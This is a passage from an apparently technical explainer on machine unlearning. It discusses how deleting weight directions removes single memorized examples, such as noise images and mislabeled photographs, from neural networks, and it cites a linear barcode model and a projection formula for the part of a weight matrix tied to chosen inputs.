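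The network was more likely to lose the label of a noise image than that of an ordinary photograph. Mislabeled photographs went back to their true label more often than they kept the wrong one. The table shows the average effect of these single deletions on whole sets of images:

| Deleted example | Accuracy measured on | Before | 1 direction removed | 4 removed | 9 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
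| Noise image | all noise images | 100% | 98.4% | 90.5% | 75.6% |
| Noise image | new photographs | 84.3% | 84.0% | 83.8% | 83.4% |
| Mislabeled photograph | all mislabeled photographs | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Mislabeled photograph | new photographs | 73.4% | 73.2% | 72.8% | 72.4% |

Removing nine directions to delete one noise image made the network forget about 120 of the 500. The noise images probably share directions because they resemble each other, much as addresses and poems disappeared in groups in DEL. Accuracy on the training photographs stayed at 100%, so the directions that memorize noise images could be separated from those for photographs as a group, but not image by image.

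The result for mislabeled photographs is much more encouraging. Deleting one of them changed the assigned labels of only about 0.2% of the others, even though the participation ratios showed no separate group of directions for mislabeled images. So an example can have fairly specific directions without belonging to a separable group, and neither kind of separation implies the other.

A single deletion lowered accuracy on new photographs by up to a percentage point, and these losses might add up over many deletions. The test shows that the label changed, but not that the network behaved as if it had never seen the image.

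### Neurons and directions

A linear model that Bernstein and colleagues analyze helps explain how memorized examples can share weights and still be partly separable. Each example has r informative features and a "barcode" of d random features, which have nothing to do with the right answer. Some training labels contain errors, and the model fits these partly through the barcode. Deleting all the barcode weights lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

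σ² · d / (n − r − d − 1)

where n is the number of examples and σ² is the variance of the label errors. With n = 1,000, r = 10 and d = 100, the improvement is 0.11σ². This also suggests why removing memorization made Merullo and colleagues' image classifier more accurate.

When n is much larger than d, each example adds a term to all the barcode weights, proportional to its label error times its barcode, so no weight belongs to a single example. Subtracting one example's term changes the prediction for that example in proportion to d, but typically changes the prediction for any other example only in proportion to √d, because two random barcodes hardly overlap. With d = 100, the effect on the target is about ten times as large as on any one other example. Setting a single barcode weight to zero does not affect the target more than other examples.

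How specific a direction can be depends on how much other data uses it. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, give a formula for the part of a weight matrix W that responds to a chosen set of inputs:

W⁺ = W Σ₊(Σ₊ + Σ₋)†

Σ₊ is the sum of xxᵀ over the chosen inputs x, Σ₋ is the same sum over all other inputs, and † denotes a generalized inverse. In the simplest case, subtracting W⁺ reduces the weights' response along a direction by the percentage of the squared activation along it that comes from the chosen inputs, whether that is 90% or 1%.

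Kwon and colleagues tested the method mainly on groups of examples, such as whole image classes and a set of questions about invented authors. On the questions, the method lowered a measure of exact memorization in Llama 3.2 1B from 1 to 0.03, but it also reduced the model's general usefulness by about 7%.

The formula also shows what would happen with a single input x. Subtracting W⁺ would remove a fraction h of the layer's response to x, where

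h = xᵀ(Σ₊ + Σ₋)†x

This fraction lies between 0 and 1, and the fractions for all inputs sum to at most the number of neurons feeding into the layer. If 2,000 neurons feed into a layer and the data contain a million inputs, the average h is at most 0.002, and at most 2,000 inputs could have a direction entirely to themselves. Subtracting a larger multiple of W⁺ would remove more of the response to x but also change the responses to other inputs more.

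This limit applies to directions in a layer's input. The weights have many more directions, and Bernstein and colleagues used these for their single deletions. For example, the 500-neuron network of Doshi and colleagues has 145,500 weights for its 1,650 wrong answers, so each answer could have its own direction in the weights even though it can't have its own neuron. But training may not produce such directions, as the noise images show.

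A single neuron is therefore often too coarse a unit for deleting one example from an ordinary network. MemSinks and NULLs avoid this problem by assigning sets of neurons to texts or sources before training. Without such assignments, knowing which neurons or directions the network uses for memorizing helps preserve its general ability during a deletion, but not the other memorized examples that rely on the same neurons or directions.
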